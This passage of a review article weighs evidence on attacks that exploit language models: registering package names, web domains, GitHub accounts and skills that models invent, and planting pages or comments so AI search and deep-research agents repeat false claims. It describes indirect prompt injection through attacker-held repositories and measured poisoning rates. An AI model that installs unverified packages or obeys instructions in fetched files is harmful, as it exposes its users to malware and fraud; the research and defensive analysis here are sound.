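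He traced all of them to a single update to a public repository on 17 October 2025. It added 47 "skills" that a language model had written and that apparently nobody had reviewed. Skills are text files with instructions for an agent on how to carry out a task. At least two of these files included an instruction to run `react-codeshift` with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. None of the 237 repositories was well known, and about 100 were direct copies that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

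In the usual account of slopsquatting, the attacker relies on a model giving the same false name to many people. Here a model may have needed to invent the name only once, because people then copied the file. Measurements of how often models repeat false names don't capture this route, because even a name that a model would hardly ever repeat can reach many users through a popular set of instructions.

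After Eriksen registered the name, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and then four, one, three, one and three on the following days. Eriksen says that previously unregistered names normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. By that standard, only the 12 later downloads were unusual. The daily counts and the baseline make his evidence easier to interpret than a three-month total, although he gives only a range for the other packages.

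Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is plausible, but a person trying out the command or a late scanner would leave the same download record. npx also prompts for confirmation before it installs a new package, and Eriksen assumes that agents and most people agree without checking.

Lanyado's package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, or about 330 times a day, while Eriksen's react-codeshift got between two and three downloads a day after the first day. Neither figure is likely to be typical, because Lanyado chose a name connected to very popular software and Eriksen chose one that he kept finding.

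### How often people register invented names

Churilov followed a much larger set, the 2,282 names that his five models invented in April 2026. By 7 November, someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%.

On 29 April, Churilov privately sent his list of universal names to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day he published it by mistake in his project's public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Earlier versions of the paper also printed a few of the names. Churilov used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, and he wrote down his plan before checking the registries.

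| Names | Number | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |

These groups aren't fully comparable, because the published names are also the ones that models give most often. For the main test, Churilov compared published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, limiting both groups to names of similar frequency and length. None of the 87 published names had been registered, while two of the 101 unpublished names had. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

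This is weak evidence that publication has no effect. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With groups of this size, Churilov calculates that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, and less chance of detecting anything smaller. Suppose publication had doubled the chance that someone would register a name, from 1% to 2%. The probability of finding no registrations among 87 names would still be

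0.98⁸⁷ ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. The confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but from a base of 1% that leaves room for the rate to triple.

The list may also have reached few attackers. People downloaded an archived copy only 20 times, and one person made a public copy of the repository. The study therefore gives some evidence that attackers don't rush to register published names, but it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

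### Why a registration doesn't reveal intent

Churilov could say little about what most of the 25 packages were for:

| What Churilov found | Packages |
|---|---|
| Published with files, which he did not inspect | 22 |
| Malware, which npm removed | 1 |
| An empty package that its publisher calls a name reservation | 1 |
| An empty package with no stated purpose | 1 |

The number of malicious packages could therefore be anywhere from one to 23. The study may also have missed others. When PyPI removes a malicious package, no creation date remains, so Churilov couldn't tell whether such packages appeared before or after the models gave their names. He left them out of the count, including two that had been on the earlier universal list.

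A registrant may be an attacker, but Churilov notes that researchers and defenders also reserve names. Other registrants may be programmers who needed a name for a real project, since the names models invent tend to describe sensibly what a package might do. The study doesn't compare these names with equally plausible ones that models don't invent, so it can't show that a model's mistake makes anyone more likely to register a name.

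The share of names is also a poor measure of how many users are at risk, because the universal names alone make up 42% of the invented mentions. By November, someone had registered only one of these 104 names, and that package is empty. Anyone who tried to install one of them then would have received either an error or the empty package. That could change whenever somebody registers another.

### Names with a history of malware

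Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had previously carried malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced them all with harmless placeholders before the test. The other ten were Python names with records from before 2026 in OSV, a public vulnerability database. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware.

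The 13 npm names are less dangerous than this suggests because npm now holds them. When Socket reviewed an earlier version of the universal list, it judged that attackers could not exploit such a placeholder. The Python packages are no longer on PyPI, so their risk depends on whether PyPI would let somebody else use the names.

The malware records don't show why anyone chose these names. An attacker might have registered a name after noticing that models invent it. Or the attacker might have picked it as an ordinary typosquat, and a model could later have learned it from text that mentioned the package. The records also don't all point to criminals. According to an episode of the OpenSourceMalware show, bug bounty researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages that entered OSV between October 2024 and January 2025.

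Durnas describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`. The real package, which finds unneeded lines in JavaScript code, is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The malicious one was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February, and npm has since taken over the name. Durnas considers it a possible case of slopsquatting and says Aikido has seen other malware whose names fit the pattern, but she adds that the company "can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". A model might well shorten the real name this way, though a person might too.

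### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, the first detailed account, counted 788. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 affected components, and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) listed 789 different packages. When a program loads one of them, the package downloads further malware for the victim's operating system. OpenSourceMalware says this malware gives the attacker remote access and steals data.

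If all these names had come from models, this would be by far the largest known case of slopsquatting. OpenSourceMalware's title presents it as slopsquatting, but the text says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The report describes no test in which a model produced any of the names. The Hacker News (2026) quoted the cautious wording, but the headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states as fact that nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations.

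Sonatype's analysis offers a simpler explanation for the names. It found that the attacker seemed to be automating the creation of accounts and packages, and that many names combined other words with recurring terms such as "bnpl", a common abbreviation for "buy now, pay later". A short program could generate hundreds of such names without a language model. Some might match names that models invent, because models also combine familiar words, but that would be a coincidence. Neither Sonatype nor Socket mentions AI models in describing the campaign.

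There is also some evidence that the campaign was a form of dependency confusion. OpenSourceMalware suspects that it grew out of an earlier campaign called Moika, which published over 250 npm packages in spring 2026 and also focused on Russian financial companies. The Hacker News describes Moika as a dependency confusion campaign. Sonatype reports that many of the August packages had version numbers beginning with 35, which is unusual for a new package. A high version number helps an attacker's package take precedence over a company's internal package with the same name, but it has no obvious use if no other package has that name. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is at least as good as the evidence for slopsquatting, and the attacker may have had several kinds of victim in mind.

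Researchers could test the slopsquatting explanation by comparing OpenSourceMalware's list of packages with the names that models invented in earlier studies. They would also need a second list of names, made by combining similar words at random, to see how many matches to expect by chance.

An earlier headline, ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* (2024), also overstated the evidence. The article reported on Lanyado's experiment, and the only person it describes registering an invented name is Lanyado, whose package was empty.

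### Grading the evidence

In the table below, "demonstrated" means a researcher deliberately caused what the claim describes, "observed" means someone found it happening without arranging it, and "inferred" means the claim fits the evidence but other explanations remain.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can register a name that models give, and other people's systems will download the package | Demonstrated | Lanyado's and Eriksen's packages |
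| An invented name can spread because people copy it | Observed | `react-codeshift` in 237 repositories, though the evidence that a model invented it is indirect |
| People register a small share of invented names | Observed | 25 of 2,282 in about six months |
| Someone has published malware under a name that a model had already invented | Observed | One npm package in Churilov's study |
| The downloads came from people or agents following a model | Inferred | Fairly strong for `react-codeshift`, weaker for `huggingface-cli` |
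| Attackers choose names because models invent them | Inferred | Names that fit the pattern, such as `unused-imports` |
| The August 2026 campaign used names from models | Inferred, weakly | The names look plausible, but nobody has reported testing them against models |

None of these investigations identifies a developer who installed malware because a model had invented its name. Such a case would be hard to document, because the model's answer is usually in a private conversation and the registry records only a download. The lack of a confirmed victim is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that is easier to trace.

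## Registering web addresses and repositories that models invent

Slopsquatting can work in any open namespace, meaning a system in which anyone can claim a name that nobody holds. Web domains and GitHub accounts are open namespaces, as package registries are, and language models invent names in all three.

People exploited unclaimed domains long before models gave out web addresses. *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* (2024) collects cases in which an owner forgot to renew a domain that others still relied on. At the end of 1999 Microsoft let passport.com lapse, and a stranger paid the renewal fee, which Microsoft reimbursed. In 2021 attackers registered the lapsed domain of a discontinued WordPress plugin and used it to inject malicious code into the plugin. These attackers had to find a once-correct domain that its owner had abandoned.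 A model can send people to a domain that has never existed, which an attacker can register without waiting for an owner to let it lapse.

### Phantom domains

A phantom domain is a web domain that a model invents and an attacker has registered or could register. The term comes from *Phantom Squatting*, a report published on 30 June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

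Many of the web addresses that models invent use a real domain. In docs.example.com/setup, the domain is example.com, "docs" is a subdomain and "setup" is a path. Whoever holds the domain controls the rest of the address, so if a model invents a path or subdomain on a real company's site, an outsider can't put anything there and the user normally gets an error. But if the model invents the domain itself, anyone can buy it and decide what visitors see.

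Unit 42 argues that web filters are poorly suited to stopping this. Many filters judge a domain by its history, such as earlier reports of fraud, and a newly registered domain has none. By the time somebody reports it, the first victims have already visited. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median detection time of 16.3 days for phishing domains (sites that imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money) that attackers had registered themselves.

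But every new phishing domain has this limited advantage, whether or not a model invented its name. The same study found a median of 86 days for legitimate sites that attackers had broken into. A new domain also lacks the good reputation that attackers value. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied hijacked subdomains and found that 98.5% of their parent domains were more than a year old. The attackers used the sites' established reputation to rank high in search results. So Unit 42 goes too far in calling a phantom domain "born clean". The domain has no record of any kind, which a filter could treat as suspicious.

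The more distinctive advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to contact victims. Phishers usually have to send a message or buy an advertisement, which a filter may catch or the recipient may distrust. When a model supplies the address, the victim has asked for the link.

### How often models give wrong addresses

In 2025 Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites, asked models of the GPT-4.1 family, in everyday wording, where to log in to 50 brands. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models named 97 different domains over several rounds. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand and five to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (owned but showing only a placeholder page).

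In Netcraft's test, 33 of the 97 different domains (34%) were wrong. Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could reach a site the brand doesn't own, and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) gives 34% as the share of wrong answers. But the share of domains that are wrong can differ from the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right address to 98 users out of 100 and a different wrong one to each of the other two. Two of its three domains are wrong, although 98% of the users reach the right site. The test shows that ordinary questions can produce unclaimed login addresses, but not how often. Netcraft also found that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, which it attributes to their appearing less often in training data.

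Unit 42 worked on a far larger scale. Its researchers covered 913 brands with 685,339 prompts, which they ran on two small models released in April and June 2025. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses:

| What Unit 42 found | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that security databases already listed as malicious | 13,229 | 0.6% |
| Addresses that did not exist | 809,455 | 37% |
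| Unregistered domains derived from the non-existent addresses | about 250,000 | – |

Unlike phantom domains, the 13,229 malicious addresses were already live, and two-thirds of them distributed malware. A model may have learned such an address from its training text or invented one that an attacker already held. The figure is therefore not a count of attacks on invented names, although a user who follows one of these links is in danger either way.

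The figure of 250,000 phantom domains is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the report. Unit 42 classes about half of the non-existent addresses as false paths on real sites, 39.5% as false subdomains of existing domains, and only 10.8%, or about 87,630, as addresses on unregistered domains. But 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. Most likely, many of the "subdomain" addresses were also on unregistered domains, as in the report's main example, where the models put invented subdomains in front of a domain that nobody owned. The true number of phantom domains is probably large, but the exact figure is too uncertain to quote reliably.

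The 37% also doesn't reflect what ordinary users would encounter. The researchers built prompts that exploit known weaknesses of models, such as their readiness to accept a false premise, to find as many invented domains as possible. Like Netcraft, they counted distinct addresses rather than answers. The study's comparison of temperature settings is more informative, and it shows that making the models less random did not remove the errors, as with package names. The share of non-existent addresses was 34.6% at a temperature of 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5.

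### Montana Empire

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains to see whether anyone would register them. In its best-documented case, the two models produced 13 addresses on 8 March 2026 that all used the same unregistered domain, which resembled that of an online marketplace run by a national postal service. The models produced the domain at every temperature, including the lowest.

Someone registered the domain 23 days later, on 31 March, and set up a copy of the marketplace. Unit 42 detected the registration the same day. The site ran on Montana Empire, a phishing kit, which is a ready-made set of files for running a fraudulent site. It collected card details, bank transfers and identity documents, and let its operator handle victims' one-time passcodes by hand. The attacker had left the kit's files on the server, including logs from an AI coding assistant that had helped write them.

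The report lists five other cases:

| What the site imitated | When someone registered the domain |
|---|---|
| A national postal service's app | 51 days after a model first gave it |
| A sports betting operator | 45 days after |
| A second betting operator | 40 days after |
| A regional European bank | 35 days after (the domain had had an earlier owner) |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before |

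### Whether the attackers got the names from models

Unit 42 treats these cases as proof that criminals are exploiting invented domains. It concludes that the attacker in the Montana Empire case and the researchers reached the domain "via the same mechanism", a model's prediction. The published evidence doesn't establish this. The logs show that the attacker used an AI assistant to copy the real shop and write the software, but the report quotes nothing from them about how the attacker chose the domain.

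An older phishing technique may explain the match. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) describes registering a brand's name with an extra word attached, which deceives recipients because they can't easily tell whether the brand owns the longer name. Models also invent domains by combining a brand with a plausible word, so a criminal looking for a convincing bank address may register one that a model would also invent, without ever consulting the model.

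The bank in the Emirates seems to be an example of this. An attacker registered that domain on 1 April 2025. One of the two models came out that month and the other in June, so the attacker can't have taken the name from the June model and is very unlikely to have taken it from the April one. The case also contradicts the report's statement that both models were released before anyone registered the malicious domains. An earlier model might have suggested the name, but there is no evidence of that. Unit 42 writes that in such cases models and attackers "independently converged" on the same name, which could also have happened with Montana Empire.

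Some matches could be due to chance, because the watch list contains about 270 guesses for each brand. If, hypothetically, criminals registered 2,500 domains imitating these brands while the researchers were watching, and the list contained one in 500 of the names criminals would have chosen anyway, five registrations would match the list even if no criminal had consulted a model. Unit 42 does not report how many matches to expect by chance. As with package names, a fair test would need a comparison group of equally plausible domains that the models did not produce.

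The report also doesn't describe anyone reaching one of these sites through a model's answer. The criminals may have sent the links by email or text message, as phishers normally do. And Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells products that protect against it and lists them at the end of the report.

OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, repeats Unit 42's inference without these doubts and adds no evidence. It classifies the report as an incident in which hallucinated domains had already led to stolen credentials.

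The study shows that a model can name some fraudulent domains weeks before criminals register them. That could help defenders even if no criminal has ever asked a model for a name. The study is weaker evidence about how criminals work. The claim that they choose domains because models invent them is possible but untested, like the similar claim about the npm campaign of August 2026.

### Repositories and their owners

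A repository holds a project's files on a site such as GitHub. Its address contains the owner's account name, followed by the project's name. Different accounts can have projects with the same name, so the owner's name is needed to identify the right one. People tend to remember only the project's name. If that is all they give a coding agent when they ask it to clone (download a copy of) the repository, the agent has to supply the owner's name.

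Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested how well models recall repository addresses from memory. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 projects, repeating every request 100 times. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, and 0.9% of the time for five created between 2013 and 2018. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

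Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since the models could have learned only about projects that existed when their training ended. This is convincing for most of the recent projects. An owner's name often has nothing to do with the project, so a model that hasn't seen the name can't work it out, as with the birthdays in the theory of Kalai and colleagues. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the old projects were also more popular. Each of the five had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while none of the recent ones had much more than 50,000. Models might do worse on a little-known project from 2015 than on these famous ones.

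An attacker can't use every wrong address. Many pointed to a real account unrelated to the project, and only that account's holder can add a repository to it. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account name was still available to register. This share measures exposure better than the share of wrong addresses does, and it ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

The models' answers overlapped little, as they did for packages in the 2024 study. Of the 1,616 different addresses the models gave, only 18 were both available and given by more than one model. But Spira and colleagues found that some available addresses came from all six models, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several products.

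### Skills

Agents also install skills, the instruction files that spread an invented npm name in Eriksen's investigation, and several public registries now distribute them. In a second experiment, Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run programs on its user's computer, to install 14 real skills by their display names in the registry. In 127 of 140 tries (91%), it chose an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked these skills because their names exposed weaknesses found in earlier tests, so the rate doesn't apply to skills in general.

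In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a broader sample of 15,000 prompts, some from developer forums and some based on descriptions of published skills. They sent these to 12 combinations of models and agent software, and counted a name as invented only if it was missing from both the skill registries and GitHub. Depending on the system, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names it recommended were invented.

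Users would receive false names less often than these shares suggest, because the systems often recommended nothing. Claude Code gave no skill for 90.9% of the prompts, and 34.6% of the names it did give were invented. False names also recurred when Yuan and colleagues repeated prompts ten times, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving its most common false name 7.8 times on average. Of the 5,669 invented names, 7.2% came from more than one system, and these accounted for 15.3% of all false recommendations.

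### What web search changes

The 92.4% applies to models answering from memory. Many coding agents can search the web first, and Spira and colleagues measured the difference in 1,500 runs of one such agent, Cursor's command-line tool, with three models and five recent projects. They could check an address in 1,381 of the runs:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
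| The agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent, not the researchers, decided when to search. Other results from the same experiment make it unlikely that such a large gap arose because the agent searched mainly for projects that were easier to find. The researchers did control the wording of each request, which strongly affected whether the agent searched. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent searched in 99% of runs and was wrong in 12% when told to clone a project. When asked to print the command for cloning the same projects, it searched in 2% of runs and was wrong in 98%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent searched more often when asked to print the command than when told to clone the project, and it made correspondingly fewer errors.

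Search helps a great deal, but users can't count on models to search. Whether they do depends on the model, the software around it and the wording of the prompt. Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs, and 82% of the usable addresses it gave were wrong. Search rates also vary in ordinary chat. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

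When chatbots do search, they seldom cite invented addresses. Amani and colleagues also studied real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They classed between 0.3% and 2% of the addresses that each service cited after searching as probably invented, because the page didn't exist and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The true rates may be lower, since most of these addresses had come from the search results and many were probably real pages that had disappeared before anyone archived them.

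*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a similar method and found higher rates, from 3.0% to 13.3%, for ten systems with access to search, most of them older models. Google's deep research agent, which writes long reports and cited 113 addresses per question, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of only 3.5%. Neither study separates invented domains from invented pages on real sites, so the share that an outsider could register must be lower.

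The experiment with skills is an exception. Yuan and colleagues gave search tools to 11 of their 12 systems and told them to search before answering, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented 49.4% of the different names it gave. The false names were often ordinary descriptions of a task or the names of real programs, so a search for one returns plenty of results even if no skill has that name. A search for a GitHub project is more likely to lead to the project's own page, which contains the correct address. When Yuan and colleagues instead gave four open models lists of real skills, the average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%.

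An attacker can also undo some of the benefit of search. A search can correct a false address while nobody owns it, because it finds nothing there. Once an attacker has registered the name and put up a convincing page, the search may find that page. Rao and colleagues cut dead links to under 1% by letting models test whether each address worked, but a phishing site would also pass, because the test doesn't show who controls the address. The 93.4% comes from runs in which the researchers had not registered the false names, so it doesn't measure how well search performs against an attacker who has.

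### When an agent fetches the resource

An agent can act on an invented address, just as it can install an invented package, "without any human decision point", as Unit 42 puts it. The user may type only a project's name, and the agent supplies the owner, downloads the files and starts reading them. The user may see the false part of the address only in the agent's log, or not at all.

The agent may also follow instructions contained in a file it fetches. A language model receives both its user's request and the file's contents as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from material it is only meant to work on. Someone who controls the file can exploit this by writing instructions into it, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker usually needs a way to get text in front of a particular agent, for example by emailing its user. An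 attacker who registers an invented address can instead publish the text there once and wait for agents to fetch it.

Spira and colleagues tested the whole sequence on six coding tools, and the agent fetched their repository and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of runs. To protect other users, they published only a harmless copy of the real project and added the hostile text on their own machines, so the tests didn't show whether GitHub would have detected and removed a malicious version. Some tools read the downloaded instructions immediately, while others read them only after the user asked a natural next question, such as how to run the project.

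Asking the user for permission may not help much. Someone who leaves out the owner's name probably doesn't know it, so they have little basis for rejecting a wrong one in a confirmation message.

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues notified did not regard this as a flaw in their own products. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that the report fell outside their bug bounty programmes, in part because these exclude problems with the content of a model's output. Cursor's programme excludes attacks that rely on prompt injection. Google passed the report to a product team. ClawHub, the registry that OpenClaw uses, accepted that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk but stressed that it scans skills for malicious content. It was considering reserving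 the riskiest names and making assistants look up a skill's record before installing it.

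## Experiments in planting content for models to cite

Planted content is material that someone publishes so that AI systems will retrieve, repeat or cite it. Unlike registering a name that a model has already invented, this attack doesn't depend on the model making a mistake. The attacker supplies the false statement, and the model can spread it by accurately summarizing the page.

For an attacker who plants content, the pages an AI system will read for a particular question, and whether any of them will contradict the planted one, therefore matter more than the false answers the model tends to give. The attacker doesn't need to know those answers.

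### From a web page to a cited answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages by which AI search services answer questions. The service first rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries. A search engine returns candidate pages, and a ranking program scores them for relevance and credibility. A language model then writes an answer from the selected passages and adds links to its sources.

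A planted page can drop out at any stage. The search engine may miss it, the ranking program may put it too low, or the model may read it and leave it out. The model may also cite the page without repeating its distinctive claims. Let *E* be the event that the service retrieves the planted page, and *M* the event that its answer repeats the planted claim. If the claim has no other way into the answer, then

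P(*M*) = P(*E*) × P(*M* | *E*),

where P(*M* | *E*) is the chance that the model repeats the claim once it has the page. Better summaries don't necessarily reduce this chance. A model that keeps close to its sources makes fewer things up, but it may also repeat a false source more faithfully.

When a model cites a planted page, the citation can be accurate even though the claim is false, because the page exists and contains the claim. A reader who follows an invented link usually finds nothing, but one who follows a link to a planted page finds the claim as the answer gave it. That reader can discover the error only from a source that doesn't depend on the planted page.

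### Predictable sources and data voids

Liu and colleagues measured which sites AI search services cite. In March 2026 they asked ten services the same 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Each service's 20 most-cited domains accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin, from the Chinese company Baidu) of its citations.

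The services tended to cite different domains. On average, two services' lists of 20 domains had an overlap of only 0.201, by the measure Churilov used for invented package names. Some of the Chinese services cited their owners' sites disproportionately often. Sites owned by Baidu received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share from the other services. A planted page that reaches the users of one service may therefore never reach the users of another.

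Among the ten domains that each AI search service cited most, an average of 8.2 accepted posts from ordinary users. AI search therefore often draws on sites where a stranger can add content, as in a package registry. The figure counts sites rather than pages, so it doesn't mean that users wrote 82% of the cited material.

The other predictable element is the question. A data void is a question that few reliable pages address, so a handful of planted pages can supply the answer. Even a famous subject can contain many data voids. Thousands of pages describe Paris, but there may be none about which Parisian baker is best at chess. A search will still return something, and the model might do better to respond that it has no reliable answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that chatbots were generally bad at declining questions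 they couldn't answer accurately.

### A made-up concept, an opinion and a product

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), published in Search Engine Journal in October, describes an experiment that Liu and colleagues ran in April. They wrote about a made-up concept, one side of an already widely discussed technology debate, and a made-up product. They published an article on each topic on nine public sites, 27 articles in all. The articles contained markers, distinctive phrases or figures that let the researchers trace later answers back to their text.

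They then asked the ten services five questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 1,004 answers.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages in the table are higher than the rates a user would have seen that week. They exclude services that never cited an article on the topic, and for the others they count only answers from the day of the first citation onward. Of all 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. Of those 176, 129 were about the made-up concept.

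ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity, the four services that mainly serve the English-language web, all cited the concept. Only Perplexity cited the opinion articles, and none of the four cited the product. In the summary, Southern correctly adds that the other topics "mostly didn't land", which is as important as the headline.

Services also differed in how they used the pages they found. Once Grok had begun citing the made-up concept, it repeated a marker in 53% of its answers. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker. Markers are distinctive details, and an answer can pass on an article's main point without them, so Perplexity may have repeated more of the articles' content than this suggests.

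The opinion probably did badly because the services had plenty of other pages to draw on. This explains the product less well, because the product was as new to the web as the concept. One possible reason is that only the planted articles could explain the concept, while pages about real products could help to answer the product questions, which were about whether it suited a purpose, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it. Liu and colleagues warn that the three topics differed in several ways at once, so their experiment can't isolate the cause.

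The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods, and three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker. On average, 4.9 of the ten services cited a post on a given topic, and 32.4% of all answers cited one. The success with the made-up concept was therefore not a fluke, and the first product may have failed partly because of the particular product chosen. But all ten topics were invented, so the repeat doesn't show how the services treat subjects people have already written about.

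The researchers also tested whether the choice of site mattered, using five pairs of matching articles about little-known places. They put one article in each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site that the services rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five pairs. The weakest result among the other sites was for a self-hosted blog, where 40 posts received no citations within a week. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the finding that the services repeatedly cite the same sites.

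Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking the services questions for another four days. Citations became rarer, but several services, including ByteDance's Doubao, still cited the deleted pages. These services had probably kept copies or were using an old index.

### User comments in research reports

An attacker can plant a claim without creating a new page, by adding a short text, such as a comment, to a page that AI systems already read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this method on deep-research agents, which run many searches for each long report they write.

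The agents ran many searches but kept retrieving the same pages. Zhang and colleagues gave three open-source agents 176 questions in 11 groups, on topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a cable contract. Pages from sites with user-generated content, mostly Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 groups had a page of this kind that came up for more than one question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions.

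The researchers' software intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page came up, added about 13 words recommending a business or product that didn't exist. The researchers didn't post anything online. The table gives the results for one altered page per group of questions.

| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the fake, when the page came up | Report named the fake, all runs |
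|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Reports named the fake only when the altered page had come up, so the last column is the product of the other two, as in the formula above. According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of the generated reports cited the attacker's content. That range matches the third column, which counts only runs in which the page came up. Over all runs, the agents named the fake in 22% to 37% of reports.

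In another version, the agents read whole discussion threads, with up to three altered pages per group. The planted text made up less than 4% of the material they retrieved, but they still named the fake in 18% to 31% of all runs.

Several features of the experiment make it hard to say how often this would work in practice. The researchers picked the pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be less likely to accept an unknown name. Moderators might also delete a real comment before any agent read it.

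The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without posting false material, so they only examined what those agents cite. Pages from user-generated sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's equivalent. An attack through comments would probably have much less effect on OpenAI's agent, although that agent may read pages it doesn't cite.

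The results also varied by topic. When the altered page came up, the agents named a fake roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and a fake cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the roadside service blended in with real alternatives, and that the model was less likely to accept an unknown currency.

The agents never retrieved the altered page for questions about weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues think that other sources, such as health authorities' websites, dominate those search results. They later tried 460 questions about supplements with little or no authoritative evidence, and one agent recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. This contrast would fit the second set containing more data voids, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

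Most of the other topics were not obscure, however. People have written a great deal about restaurants in Austin, Texas, but one agent still added a fictitious restaurant to its list of real ones, with a link to the altered Reddit page. Extensive coverage makes it harder to replace an established fact, but it gives less protection against a new claim that doesn't contradict anything already published, and nobody publishes a page saying that a particular restaurant doesn't exist.

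### The hot-dog champion

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

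The subject was close to a perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's graph of search interest in it was a flat line. Search interest doesn't measure how much has been written about a subject, but a question that nobody asks is unlikely to have many pages answering it.

Germain's result seems to conflict with that of the self-hosted blog, which got no citations after 40 posts. Germain is an established journalist, which may have helped his website with search engines, and the question may have had even less competition than the little-known places that Liu and colleagues wrote about. One informal test and one blog are too little evidence to say more.

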